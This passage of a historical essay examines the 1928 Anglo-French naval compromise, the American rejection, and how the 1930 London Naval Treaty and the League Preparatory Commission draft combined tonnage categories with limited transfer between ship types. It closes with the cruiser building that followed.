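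France gained the right to build any number of small submarines. It could have built the 90,000 tons it had demanded at Washington as 150 boats of 600 tons each, without using any of its allowance for larger ones. According to British Cabinet minutes, the exemption rested on the theory that small submarines were "defensive in character". *Navy Agreement*, in New Zealand's online newspaper archive Papers Past, reports a summary of the exchanged notes that the newspaper *Echo de Paris* published in October. According to that summary, the British government doubted this distinction even as it accepted it.

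In its note of 28 June, Britain also offered to stop opposing France on army reserves, the trained men whom France refused to count in any limit. This was a small concession for Britain. Cecil had hinted at it in April 1927, and Cushendun told American diplomats in August 1928 that Britain could probably never have sustained its objection (Atherton, in *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State*). But the offer alarmed the Germans, who suspected that Britain and France had made secret agreements against them.

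### How the terms leaked

On 30 July Chamberlain told Parliament that the two governments had reached a compromise, without describing it. The text they sent to the other naval powers left out the concession on army reserves. French newspapers wrote about a British concession with so much satisfaction that the *Manchester Guardian* asked what Britain had conceded, as a report in Papers Past recalled.

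Cushendun, by then acting foreign secretary, made matters worse in August by telling the Americans that he did not feel the two governments had reached any agreement on reserves. Yet the French note of 20 July had explicitly included the concession, as Carlton points out, and Britain had accepted the French terms. Washington received a full account only on 21 September, after one of William Randolph Hearst's American newspapers had published what appeared to be a French Foreign Office letter containing the naval terms. Paris police later questioned two Frenchmen, said to be government officials, whom the Hearst correspondent Harold Horan had named.

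The secrecy angered the Americans but does not explain their refusal. Kellogg had already drafted his reply when the full exchange of notes reached him. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in France (Armour)*, he told his diplomats to delete a few phrases about not knowing the full text and leave the rest as it was.

### The American refusal

The United States rejected the compromise on 28 September 1928. It did not object to Britain and France applying the terms to each other, but it would not apply them to itself.

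Kellogg complained mainly that Britain was offering the same division of cruisers that the Americans had refused at Geneva. In 1927 the British had at least discussed a limit on small cruisers, although the Americans thought it too high to be a real one, but the new offer had no such limit. In extracts printed by TIME, Kellogg called this a "new and even more objectionable form" of the proposal and pointed out that cruisers with 6-inch guns were the most numerous fighting ships in the world.

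According to Papers Past's *Turned Down*, he said the compromise would also favour Britain because its worldwide bases made small cruisers more dangerous and because it could prepare its merchant ships in peacetime to carry 6-inch guns.

Kellogg denied that smaller submarines were less dangerous, arguing that they had the same destructive force and could carry 5-inch guns. The United States would gladly abolish submarines if every country did, but otherwise it wanted a limit on all of them.

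He wrote that a treaty that left so many types of ship unlimited would neither end competition nor save money. This was his strongest argument, and it did not depend on American needs.

### Limiting some ships and leaving others free

Admiral Jones made the same point when he warned that the powers "must not close the spigot and leave the bunghole open". A spigot is the small tap on a barrel, and the bunghole is the much larger hole used to fill it.

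The cruiser prices that *Headway* published in 1927 show how this could happen. If a treaty stopped a navy from building five 10,000-ton cruisers, its government could spend the money on 6,000-ton cruisers instead.

| | Five large cruisers | Nine small cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| Total tonnage | 50,000 | 54,000 |
| Cost to build | £10,700,000 | £10,350,000 |
| Annual maintenance | £1,075,000 | £1,350,000 |

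The limit leaves the navy with 4,000 more tons of cruisers than it would otherwise have, and raises its maintenance bill by a quarter. A rival that fears for its trade now has to hunt for nine raiders instead of five.

The result depends on the government spending the money on other ships rather than saving it, and on the unlimited type doing much the same work as the limited one. Small cruisers could raid and protect trade nearly as well as large ones, at least for a navy with plenty of bases. A 600-ton submarine was an even closer substitute for a 650-ton one. Partial limits would work better if the unlimited ships could not do the work of the limited ones.

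Britain could reply that the Washington treaty, which the United States had signed, had the same fault. In its White Paper of October 1928, the British government called the compromise "admittedly incomplete" but noted that it would have added two more classes to the two that the treaty limited (Papers Past's *Cards on the Table*). A government speaker quoted in Auckland Star's *Britain's Answer* (1928) said that ministers took what they could get when they could not get everything they wanted.

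That is a reasonable defence of an incomplete treaty if the gaps affect everyone about equally. Here Britain and France had left out the ships they most wanted to build. The United States would have gained something too, because it had a great many destroyers, which the compromise also left unlimited. But it had no use for large numbers of small cruisers, and the limits would have affected its proposed cruiser fleet more than any other.

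How badly the Americans would have fared depended on the common maximum for heavy cruisers, which nobody had specified. A maximum of 250,000 tons would have allowed them the 25 large ships they had asked for at Geneva, while 120,000 tons would have allowed only 12, the number Britain had pressed for in the last weeks of that conference. They had good reason to expect Britain to ask for the lower figure again.

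Hall sees the same weakness in interwar naval limitation as a whole, and concludes that its breakdown showed how vulnerable a system was if it left out any type of ship or any region.

### Italy and Japan

Italy also refused. The newspaper report *NAVAL ARMAMENTS* said Italy's reply virtually accused Britain and France of combining to control the Mediterranean. Cushendun had already denied that there were any secret clauses or any plan to pool the two navies.

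On paper, the compromise gave Italy the right it had long wanted to as many heavy cruisers and large submarines as France, because the same maximum applied to both. But Italy could not expect to match France in the unlimited types, because it had a small naval budget and France wanted a large force of submarines and destroyers. Small submarines also suited the Mediterranean, where no patrol had to go far from home. Italian suspicion of French intentions had some basis, because Briand had told Chamberlain during the negotiations that France needed a larger navy than Italy's.

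Japan agreed with the general purpose of the proposals, but this made little difference without the United States. Briand reportedly said "Then the naval compromise is dead" when a colleague translated the American note for him (Papers Past's *Death Blow?*).

The British Cabinet put off its answer until after the American presidential election. In late November a minister told Parliament that the reply was still under consideration (Hansard (1928)). The concession on army reserves outlasted the naval terms because British officials thought it had to stand whatever happened to the rest. France therefore kept that concession even though Britain had gained nothing on cruisers.

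In February 1929 Congress approved 15 heavy cruisers, the type that the Anglo-French compromise was meant to limit. Fanning finds that the failure at Geneva and resentment of the compromise both helped the bill to pass.

### What the Americans offered instead

In his refusal, Kellogg also said that the United States was willing to consider the special needs of France, Italy or any other naval power for a particular type of ship, if they would consider American needs in return. He suggested that each power might vary the percentage of its total tonnage in each class, within limits agreed by governments. If a power increased one class, it would have to deduct the same tonnage from others.

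This is the mixed rule described at the beginning, and it fixed the flaw Kellogg had found in the compromise. A navy could still shift spending from large cruisers to small ones, but the small ones would count toward the same total.

The proposals for transfer differed mainly in what they used to restrain it.

| Proposal | What a state could transfer | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| French compromise, 1927 | Any amount, between any types | A year's notice |
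| British Admiralty, March 1928 | Tonnage from larger types to smaller ones, except battleships and carriers | A cap on the share of submarines |
| United States, September 1928 | Tonnage between types | A percentage to be agreed |

The British and French could easily have overlooked the offer, since it came in a note that turned them down and from a president who was about to leave office and had little interest left in naval talks. When Gibson complained that autumn about having no new instructions for the Preparatory Commission, a State Department official told him that Coolidge was too disgusted with the Geneva conference to give him any useful ones.

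### Gibson's speech of 22 April 1929

Herbert Hoover, who became president in March 1929, cared more about disarmament than Coolidge did. He invited Gibson, an old friend, to the White House, and they worked out new proposals. Coolidge had told Hoover that he was not very familiar with the French plan but that, as far as he remembered, "it seemed to offer possibilities".

Gibson presented the new policy to the Preparatory Commission on 22 April. According to *NAVAL TONNAGE*, he still thought that limits by category were the simplest and fairest method. But since other governments would not accept them, the United States was willing to accept the French proposal. The proposal would give each class of ship a specified tonnage but let a state increase any class by transferring tonnage from another.

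Gibson said that the Americans were agreeing only to a method, and would negotiate later about the tonnages and the percentage that a state could transfer. They also wanted to reduce fleets, and Hoover believed that no agreement would be effective unless it covered every class, including cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Gibson praised the Washington treaty in the same speech, so he presumably did not mean to let any state transfer tonnage from submarines to battleships. He also proposed a formula that would compare ships by tonnage and by other qualities, such as age and guns.

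Gibson kept the transfer from the French compromise but spoke of a percentage, as Kellogg had in September.

Gibson's method left the percentage blank, which postponed much of the dispute. The hypothetical navy could have 55 submarines with a transfer of 10 per cent, 75 with 50 per cent and 100 with 100 per cent. Governments that wanted strict categories and those that wanted a free choice could both accept the method and then ask for very different percentages. But they would now be bargaining over one number, on which they could compromise, instead of choosing between two principles.

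The speech mattered because Britain had counted on American support for categories since 1926. If the United States accepted some transfer, Britain could no longer reject it on behalf of the largest naval powers, and France could no longer complain that those powers refused to consider its needs. British ministers had feared this outcome in 1928, when they hurried into the compromise to prevent the Americans and French from agreeing without them.

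Fred Britten, chairman of the House naval committee, called the speech a "complete surrender" of the American position at Geneva (Papers Past). This was an exaggeration, because the Americans still wanted what they had sought at Geneva, a limit on every type of auxiliary vessel. In the cruiser negotiations they had also insisted on dividing much of their own tonnage as they chose, so a limited right of transfer was closer to their conduct in 1927 than Britten admitted.

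### The British and French answers

The speech startled some delegates but not the British, because Gibson had described it to them in secret meetings beforehand. Cushendun replied that he could not commit his government to any specific proposal, but that he disagreed with none of the speech's general principles. He said that Britain also wanted to limit and reduce all classes of ship, and had only accepted a scheme that left some out for the sake of agreement.

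His account is hard to reconcile with the Cabinet's refusal in July 1927 to accept any limit on small cruisers. Accurate or not, his statement was useful to the Americans because it put Britain publicly in favour of including the ships over which the Geneva conference had failed. Officials in Washington took it as the end of the Anglo-French compromise.

France responded mainly on other subjects. On 26 April Gibson made a concession on trained reserves, and the French delegate, René Massigli, welcomed it (Papers Past's *Military Effectives*). In early May, Massigli withdrew France's demand for international supervision, which Britain and the United States had opposed since 1926. Gibson acknowledged that such concessions were not easy.

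The two sides had removed the disputes over reserves and supervision but did not begin to negotiate the percentage. Gibson reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese delegate, Sato, asked to postpone the naval clauses until governments had studied the American suggestion in detail, and that Cushendun supported him. The commission adjourned and asked its chairman to keep in touch with the main naval powers and reconvene it when they were ready.

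## How did the agreements of 1930 combine categories with transfer?

The Preparatory Commission had adjourned in 1929 to wait for the main naval powers, and in January 1930 the five Washington powers met in London. Britain and the United States had already settled most of their quarrel. Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the new British prime minister, had held talks in the summer of 1929. TIME's *Conference Brutal Parallels* reports a statement by Stimson, the head of the American delegation, that these talks had left the two countries only 24,000 tons apart on cruisers. In 1927 the gap for a treaty lasting until 1936 had been 65,000 tons.

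The London Naval Conference still had to decide how freely a navy could move tonnage between ship types. The treaty of 22 April settled this for three navies. On 9 December, the Preparatory Commission issued a looser rule for all states.

### The French proposal

France brought back its compromise of 1927, this time with a limit on how much tonnage a state could transfer. The French called the plan "transactional", meaning a compromise. *Compromise Plan*, a New Zealand newspaper report of 1 February, outlined a scheme in which each power would declare a total tonnage and a figure for each type of ship, and could then move an agreed percentage from one type to another. The report suggested "say 10 per cent", but the French had not fixed the number.

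The French memorandum, which another newspaper report, *Tonnage Problem*, quotes at length, set two conditions. No type of ship could gain or lose more than a certain tonnage, and a state had to give notice at least a year before laying down a ship that used transferred tonnage. Each state would also report the type and displacement of every new ship within a month of laying it down, and its armament at launch.

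The limit on losses was a useful addition. If dᵢ is the tonnage a state declares for a type of ship, eᵢ is its allowance after a transfer and aᵢ is the largest change permitted, the French rule was:

Σ eᵢ = Σ dᵢ, and |eᵢ − dᵢ| ≤ aᵢ for every i

If aᵢ is 10 per cent of each declared figure, the hypothetical navy of 300,000 tons could have 135,000 to 165,000 tons of cruisers, 90,000 to 110,000 tons of destroyers and 45,000 to 55,000 tons of submarines. It could therefore make only limited changes to the fleet's composition.

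The *Manchester Guardian* objected that transfer would make the real maximum for each type uncertain, and wanted it limited to a low percentage and as few types as possible. But with a fixed percentage, a rival could calculate the maximum on the day the treaty was signed. It would have to plan for 55 submarines instead of 50, but not for 300. The objection was much stronger against the 1927 version, which set no limit on the amount that could be transferred.

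At the plenary session of 30 January, the French prime minister, André Tardieu, conceded that categories suited the great naval powers, while a single total was better for states with less important navies, according to *Limitation of Navies*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. His position was close to Sweden's 1927 suggestion, except that France intended to keep transfer for itself.

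### The British counter-proposal

At the same session A. V. Alexander, the First Lord of the Admiralty, said Britain was willing to consider some transfer among the least powerful types of ship. He put forward a detailed scheme on 4 February, and the report *NAVAL ARMAMENTS* compares it with the French scheme.

| Type | French proposal | British proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and aircraft carriers | Limited transfer in or out | No transfer |
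| Heavy cruisers | Limited transfer in or out | Limited transfer out, to smaller ships |
| Light cruisers and destroyers | Limited transfer in or out | Up to 100 per cent between the two types |
| Submarines | Limited transfer in or out | Not mentioned |

Britain offered more freedom than France did to transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, but much less for other types of ship. A transfer of up to 100 per cent would have let a state put its whole allowance for light cruisers and destroyers into either type, which amounts to a global limit on the two together.

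The scheme suited Britain, which needed a large proportion of small cruisers. MacDonald explained a few days later that transfers from heavy to light cruisers would help countries with that need. He also opposed any transfer involving submarines, a question that had been left open.

The Americans wanted to keep 10,000-ton cruisers out of the transfers, but were willing to let some aircraft-carrier tonnage be used for small cruisers. Gibson still preferred categories. An American correspondent quoted by the *Press* warned that the Senate would be reluctant to approve a treaty with too wide a right of transfer.

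A percentage that looked reasonable to Britain could also be useless to small navies, which most wanted the freedom to transfer tonnage. *NAVAL ARMAMENTS* gives the example of a state with three 10,000-ton cruisers that may transfer 10 per cent of their tonnage. That is 3,000 tons, and the state cannot give up part of a cruiser.

### Italy asks for ratios first

Italy refused to choose between the proposals. Dino Grandi, who led its delegation, told the plenary session that for Italy the question was one of substance, not procedure. Italy had put two items on the agenda, the ratios between the navies and the level of each country's total tonnage, and would not commit itself on method until the conference had settled the fundamental questions. The *Press* identifies the fundamental questions as global tonnage and categories, but that must be a mistake, because those were the methods Grandi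 declined to discuss.

Italy had some reason to put ratios first, since a state cannot tell how much a right to transfer 10 per cent is worth until it knows the tonnage to which the percentage applies. The Preparatory Commission's blank tables had caused the same difficulty since 1926. But Italy wanted equality with France, and France would not grant it, so putting ratios first meant that a dispute between two navies could stop all five from discussing anything else.

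The *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent reported that the committee was close to deadlock by the evening of 4 February. Stimson and MacDonald soon published separate statements showing that Britain and the United States agreed on nearly everything. In his statement, MacDonald said that an agreement should rest on the size of ships and the tonnage in each category, not on a global tonnage. TIME reported that Tardieu went to Downing Street to complain that nobody had told him.

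### What Part III limited

Part III of the treaty, which applied only to the United States, Britain and Japan, limited auxiliary vessels. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the text. The figures below are the completed tonnage each navy could have on 31 December 1936. The last row is a sum added here, because the treaty gives no total for the four types together.

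| Type | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Sum | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

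At Geneva every plan had given Britain and the United States the same figures, so each had to accept the other's idea of a useful cruiser. The London table instead gave the Americans 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers and the British 48,700 more tons of light ones. Both had made concessions, since in 1927 the United States had wanted 25 heavy cruisers and the British Cabinet had refused any limit on light ones. With light cruisers of 6,000 tons each, Britain could have 32 of them and 47 cruisers in all. Admiral Madden had calculated the same total in 1927 when explaining why a ceiling of 400,000 tons was too low.

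Japan got 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Its overall share was 70 per cent. Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:10:7 in cruisers.

Governments also had to keep the two cruiser classes separate when navies replaced old ships. The treaty allowed a navy to replace ageing ships within a "category", but light and heavy cruisers were formally sub-categories of one category, so a navy might have claimed the right to replace old light cruisers with new heavy ones. In May and June 1930 the United States exchanged notes with Japan and Britain, and all three agreed that a cruiser could be replaced only by another of its own class. Britain reserved an exception for some ships with 7.5-inch guns.

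### The transfer clause

Part III allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the limit for the type receiving the tonnage. This specified the base for the percentage, which newspaper accounts of the French plan had left unclear.

For the United States, 10 per cent of the light-cruiser limit was 14,350 tons. If it transferred all of that from destroyers, its limits would change as follows:

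143,500 + 14,350 = 157,850 tons of light cruisers

150,000 − 14,350 = 135,650 tons of destroyers

In the other direction it could move 15,000 tons, because the destroyer limit was slightly higher.

| American limits | Light cruisers (tons) | Destroyers (tons) | Sum (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 143,500 | 150,000 | 293,500 |
| Largest transfer to light cruisers | 157,850 | 135,650 | 293,500 |
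| Largest transfer to destroyers | 128,500 | 165,000 | 293,500 |

The United States could therefore replace eight 1,500-ton destroyers with two 6,000-ton light cruisers, with 2,350 tons of its transfer allowance left. Britain could add 19,220 tons to its light cruisers, enough for three 6,000-ton ships, and Japan could add 10,045 tons, enough for one.

The treaty limited light cruisers and destroyers separately but allowed a small transfer of tonnage between them. The British proposal of 4 February would have let the United States put all 293,500 tons of its combined allowance for the two types into either one. The treaty's transfer clause let it move about a twentieth of that, which was less than 3 per cent of its whole allowance under Part III.

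The transfer clause did not require a year's notice, as the French plan did. Under another article, each power had to tell the others the type, size and largest gun of a new ship within a month after laying it down. A rival would learn of a transferred cruiser about thirteen months later than under the French plan. The delay hardly mattered because a power could transfer only enough tonnage for two extra cruisers, too few to upset the balance before the others had time to respond.

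### The American option on cruisers

Another article let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each of its last three heavy cruisers that it chose not to build. A heavy cruiser displaced about 10,000 tons, so the exchange increased the fleet's total tonnage and was not a true transfer.

The treaty does not explain the odd figure, but the arithmetic does. If the United States gave up all three ships, its cruiser tonnage would be:

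150,000 + 143,500 + (3 × 15,166) = 338,998

Britain's two cruiser limits add up to 339,000 tons. The Americans could match that total, to within two tons, if they accepted the British number of heavy cruisers. If they built all 18 of their heavy cruisers, they would have 323,500 tons, or 15,500 fewer than Britain.

The rate of exchange made one ton of heavy cruiser worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser. A global limit treats those tons as equal, so it was unusual to acknowledge that they differed in value. But the rate came from the need to match a British total, and nobody seems to have measured whether three heavy cruisers could fight 45,498 tons of light ones. In February Stimson had suggested letting either country copy the other's cruiser fleet, but the treaty gave that option only to the United States and kept Britain at 15 heavy cruisers.

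The United States also could not have its full 180,000 tons by the end of 1936, because the treaty did not allow its seventeenth heavy cruiser to be ready before 1937, or its eighteenth before 1938. With 16 complete, it would have about 160,000 tons, and Japan's 108,400 would be 68 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Charles Adams, the Secretary of the Navy, told senators that the delay was a compromise with Japan, according to the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), an abstract of the hearings that May.

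Many American admirals disliked the arrangement for reasons much like Briand's. Rear Admiral Jehu Chase said that identical ships did not serve two nations equally well. He wanted each nation to receive equal tonnage for the type of ship under discussion and to be free to use it as it thought best. Admiral Charles Hughes, the navy's senior officer, also wanted the United States and other nations to be free to build as they chose within their tonnage. He pointed out that with 18 heavy cruisers the United States would not have equal tonnage.

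Admiral William Pratt, the commander of the fleet, replied that the 8-inch-gun cruiser was the better ship. He argued that if both navies had the same tonnage, but the Americans built only heavy cruisers and the British only light ones, the Americans would be superior. He thought the treaty was better than the General Board's plan because it offered equal tonnage and did not force the navy to build any cruiser smaller than 10,000 tons.

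Pratt was right that the option was available, but Rear Admiral George Day had a fair objection. He said the United States could match Britain ton for ton only by accepting ships it did not need in place of those it preferred. France had complained of the same drawback of category limits in 1927, when the American government thought it reasonable for France to accept.

### Why the clause left out submarines and heavy cruisers

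The treaty gives no reasons for restricting transfer to light cruisers and destroyers, but the negotiating positions make them fairly clear.

Britain and the United States both wanted to abolish submarines, so they did not want to let anyone build more of them in place of destroyers. A transfer of ten per cent of the submarine limit would have added only 5,270 tons, enough for five boats of 1,000 tons, but each power would have had to plan for five more in an opponent's fleet. Such transfers would also have upset the equality in submarines that Japan had obtained.

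These arguments do not explain why the treaty barred transfers out of submarines. Britain hoped submarines would disappear, so it should have welcomed Japan exchanging them for destroyers. The negotiators may not have expected any country to ask for such a transfer, since the submarine ceiling was low and Japan valued its boats.

Heavy cruisers had been the hardest subject since 1927, and the three powers had bargained over them ship by ship. A transfer of 10 per cent into that class would have allowed each navy at least one extra heavy cruiser, contradicting the limits of 18, 15 and 12. Heavy cruisers could also defeat the light ones that Britain relied on, so Britain would accept transfers only from heavy to light. The Americans did not want their 10,000-ton ships in the scheme, and had the option on their last three instead.

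A British statement in *NAVAL ARMAMENTS* defended the exclusion of submarines on the more general ground that a ton of submarine and a ton of cruiser were not interchangeable. A ton of destroyer and a ton of light cruiser were not interchangeable either, but a rival had less to fear from a mistake in equating them. Both types did escort and patrol work, and neither could suddenly make the other side's fleet obsolete.

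### Why France and Italy stayed out

France and Italy signed the rest of the treaty, which included a limit of 2,000 tons on most submarines and a pause in building battleships, except for some replacements the two countries were already entitled to build. But the treaty record in UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) lists no ratification by either country until 6 November 1936, less than eight weeks before most of the treaty expired.

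France and Italy did not join Part III, mainly because it required a figure for each country. Those figures would have set a ratio between the two, and Italy would accept only equality. TIME reported in February that the two delegations were still at odds over the ratio. A month later, the *Sunday Times*' Paris correspondent wrote that French opinion considered the conference practically dead and would hardly regret its failure, because France had always preferred the Preparatory Commission (*Few Tears*). Some in France already favoured an agreement among the other three powers.

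The form of the limits was a lesser obstacle. France wanted a right to transfer tonnage into submarines, and Part III gave none. But later in 1930 France and Italy joined Britain, the United States and Japan in presenting the Preparatory Commission with a common text on method that left the figures blank. They could agree on a rule when it did not contain a ratio. The treaty also allowed for a later agreement to bring France and Italy into Part III.

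Their absence made the three-power limits less secure. Britain could not promise to keep to 150,000 tons of destroyers if France was free to build any number of submarines. The treaty dealt with this through a provision usually called the escalator clause. If one of the three powers decided that new construction by an outside power had materially affected its security, it could raise its limit in one or more categories. It had to tell the other two how much it was adding and why, but did not need their consent. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category.

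If Britain added 20,000 tons of destroyers in reply to French submarines, the United States could also add 20,000 and Japan about 14,000, although those submarines posed little threat to either. The escalator clause was far more flexible than the transfer clause because a navy could use it without giving up any ships. How strict the category limits were therefore depended on France and Italy, which had refused to accept them.

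### The Preparatory Commission's draft

The commission took up naval limits again in late 1930. Its report, in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), says that the new text came from seven delegations, those of the five London powers, Canada and the Irish Free State. By adopting most of this text, the commission overcame the conflict between total tonnage and categories that had prevented agreement in 1927.

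Three articles set out the system. Article 11 limited each state's total tonnage, excluding certain exempt and special ships. Article 12 referred to a table in which each state would show how it intended to divide that total among types of ship. Article 13 let a state change the division within limits that a further table would set. That table would give each state's maximum tonnage in each type and the length of notice it had to give before laying down a ship that used transferred tonnage.

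If T is the total, dᵢ the declared tonnage for a type and mᵢ the highest figure to which it can rise, the rule was:

Σ xᵢ ≤ T, and xᵢ ≤ mᵢ for every i, where mᵢ ≥ dᵢ

This is the mixed rule, with a fixed figure in place of a percentage. Unlike the French memorandum of January, it did not limit how much tonnage a navy could take from any one type. With increases of up to 10 per cent, the hypothetical navy could move 15,000 tons from submarines to cruisers and another 10,000 to destroyers, which together made up half its submarine allowance. The same percentage under the French memorandum would have let it take only 5,000 tons from submarines. The omission did little harm, since rivals rarely object when a navy gives up tonnage in a type.

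The commission left all the tonnages and notice periods blank. The few figures in the draft, it explained, were illustrations. But it did adopt three rules for filling in the transfer table, and called them an integral part of the system:

- The conference had to consider each power's special circumstances and the types of ship involved.
- Powers with a total of no more than 100,000 tons, a figure given as an illustration, would have "full freedom of transfer as regards surface ships".
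- For larger navies, the amount of transfer should vary in inverse ratio to total tonnage.

The rule for small navies solved the problem of the state with three cruisers, which could scrap one and put all 10,000 tons into destroyers. It would help the 100,000-ton neighbour in the earlier example less, because that navy mostly wanted submarines. The neighbour could divide its 50,000 tons of surface ships however it liked, but its freedom to enlarge its submarine force would depend on the figure the conference gave it. Because the threshold was sharp, a navy of 101,000 tons might gain by giving up a destroyer or two to qualify.

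The rule for larger navies is harder to interpret. Read literally, it means that a navy twice as large may transfer half as many tons. The drafters may have meant that it may transfer half the percentage, in which case both navies could transfer the same number of tons. The table shows both readings for navies of different sizes, assuming that a navy of 300,000 tons may transfer 15,000.

| Total tonnage | Transfer if the tonnage varies inversely | Transfer if the percentage varies inversely |
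|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 30,000 tons (20%) | 15,000 tons (10%) |
| 300,000 | 15,000 tons (5%) | 15,000 tons (5%) |
| 600,000 | 7,500 tons (1.25%) | 15,000 tons (2.5%) |
| 1,200,000 | 3,750 tons (0.3%) | 15,000 tons (1.25%) |

Stimson had put the British and American fleets at about 1,200,000 tons each. On the literal reading, a fleet of that size could transfer 3,750 tons, or two large destroyers. This was much less than the London treaty already allowed the two powers, which may be why the American delegate said he assumed that the rule did not apply to powers that had signed the Washington and London treaties. His reading would have exempted all five main naval powers, including France and Italy, and the rule would have applied only to medium-sized navies that had signed neither treaty.

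The three London powers could not use the draft to escape Part III, because Article 13 applied only where a state had not accepted stricter conditions in another treaty. States outside Part III could choose the draft's single class for light cruisers and destroyers, and so avoid the transfer rules for those ships. France had asked in January for these ships to be grouped together, and Britain had offered much the same thing on 4 February by proposing a 100 per cent transfer.

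### What governments reserved

Almost every government accepted the three transfer rules, but they disagreed about what the rules meant. Cecil, again representing Britain, said that the rule on special circumstances governed the other two. On that view, a great power could argue at the conference that a small state's circumstances did not justify full freedom of transfer.

The Swedish delegate objected that small navies had received the three rules as compensation for accepting many provisions from the Washington and London treaties, and said he could not agree to any interpretation that weakened them. Nine other delegations supported him or made similar statements. The Finnish delegate wanted all three rules to have equal weight, and the Dutch delegate made a formal reservation. Cecil added that any state could still ask the conference for any class of ship. That helped a state choose its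 first fleet but not make the later changes that a right of transfer was meant to allow.

Italy agreed with Britain about the rule on special circumstances. Italy would let countries move tonnage freely from submarines to destroyers and small cruisers, but would oppose transfers in the opposite direction. This distinction was reasonable and would have improved the London treaty. It would also have restricted France, which wanted a large submarine force. The Spanish delegate objected that the text was a compromise and that only Britain had qualified it when the commission adopted it.

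In 1927, according to the League of Nations, Italy accepted only a limit on total tonnage, with six months' notice of each new ship's characteristics. In 1930 it instead proposed to drop the table of totals and keep only the table of categories. This may have been partly a simplification, since the categories would add up to a total anyway, but it would have removed the figure that Italy had once insisted on. Italy also repeated Grandi's condition that it could not finally agree to any method before the powers had settled their proportions and maximum tonnages.

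Yugoslavia was building a navy almost from nothing, so its total under the convention would cover only the first part of the fleet it planned, whereas an established naval power's total would cover the most it needed. Yugoslavia reserved the right to list separately the part of its programme that it would build while the convention lasted, and Finland joined this reservation. Several other states said that the totals should not bind them as a precedent after the convention ended.

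The commission also added to the draft an article, proposed by Britain, that would cap each state's annual spending on naval material. Like global tonnage, a spending cap lets a state choose its ships, but it limits their total price instead of their total weight. France and Japan objected, the United States repeated its general reservation, and even Britain made its acceptance depend on what other naval powers did.

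### Whose rule was it?

Part III was much closer to the British and American position than to the French one. It set a ceiling for each type of ship but none for the whole fleet, and it let each navy transfer only a few per cent of its tonnage between types. Britain had dropped its demand for a fixed number of ships in every category and kept a fixed number only for heavy cruisers. The transfer clause bore little resemblance to the French proposal, since it covered two types of ship and left out submarines.

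The draft convention followed the French plan in form. It began with a total, then let each state declare a division and change it after notice. Article 13 repeated the structure of the French memorandum, including the exception for stricter conditions in special treaties. But France had moved far from Briand's demand to divide a single tonnage freely. The 1930 draft also had five or six categories, up from four in the French compromise of 1927, which had put all surface ships under 10,000 tons in one category.

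The result was close to what France had wanted for small navies, at least in surface ships, but for larger navies it depended on figures that had not been set. If the conference set each state's highest permitted tonnage equal to its declared tonnage, states could not transfer tonnage between categories, and the French articles would have the same effect as the British rule.

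## What did navies build under these rules, and why were the rules dropped by 1936?

No navy built a ship under the transfer rules of the 1930 draft, because no conference ever filled in its blank tables. Navies built under the Washington treaty, which let all five powers lay down any number of cruisers, provided that no ship exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns above 8 inches. From 1930, Part III of the London treaty also capped the total cruiser tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy had no such cap, so comparing the two groups gives a rough test of its effect.

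### Cruisers before and after the 1930 limit

| Power | Heavy cruisers laid down, February 1922 to April 1930 | May 1930 to 1936 | Limit in the 1930 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| United States | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Japan | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| France | 6 | 1 | None |
| Italy | 5 | 2 | None |

Most of these ships were close to the largest size that the Washington treaty allowed. Hall writes that the treaty limits almost entirely determined the design of the heavy cruiser. Even Britain, which had argued for small cruisers at Geneva, laid down none with 6-inch guns between the Washington and London treaties. It had said that small cruisers suited it only if other navies built them too.

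The 1930 limit seems to have worked, since Britain and Japan had already laid down all the ships it allowed them and stopped there. But France and Italy, which had no limit, laid down only three more between them, so a shortage of money and a preference for other ships must explain some of the decline everywhere.

Historians disagree about how much building the treaty prevented. Hall thinks that Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser race in 1929 that would have taken both far above the London limits. According to *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an article on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, fleets would probably not have been much larger without the treaties, because neither government would have tolerated another race. Congress had authorised 23 heavy cruisers by February 1929 and the treaty allowed 18, so on paper the treaty prevented at least five. But Hall also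 finds that Britain and the United States kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines well below the treaty maximum for the first four years. Only Japan was at or near its ceiling in every type.

### The light cruiser grows

The London treaty limited the size of a light cruiser's guns but not their number, and the ship could still displace 10,000 tons.

Japan took advantage of this first. In 1931 it laid down the first two of four *Mogami*-class cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. A *Mogami* fired about 1,850 pounds of shell in a full broadside, compared with 2,050 pounds for a British heavy cruiser with eight 8-inch guns, but the *Mogami*'s smaller guns could fire faster. The Americans and the British followed with large light cruisers of their own.

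| Class | Laid down by the end of 1936 | Declared size (tons) | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* (Japan) | 4 | 8,500 | Fifteen 6.1-inch |
| *Brooklyn* and *St. Louis* (United States) | 9 | About 10,000 | Fifteen 6-inch |
| Town (Britain) | 10 | 9,100 to 10,000 | Twelve 6-inch |

Ten older light cruisers took up 70,500 tons of the American navy's 143,500-ton allowance. The remaining 73,000 tons were enough for seven new ships of 10,000 tons or twelve of 6,000, and the navy, which had always wanted large cruisers, chose the seven.

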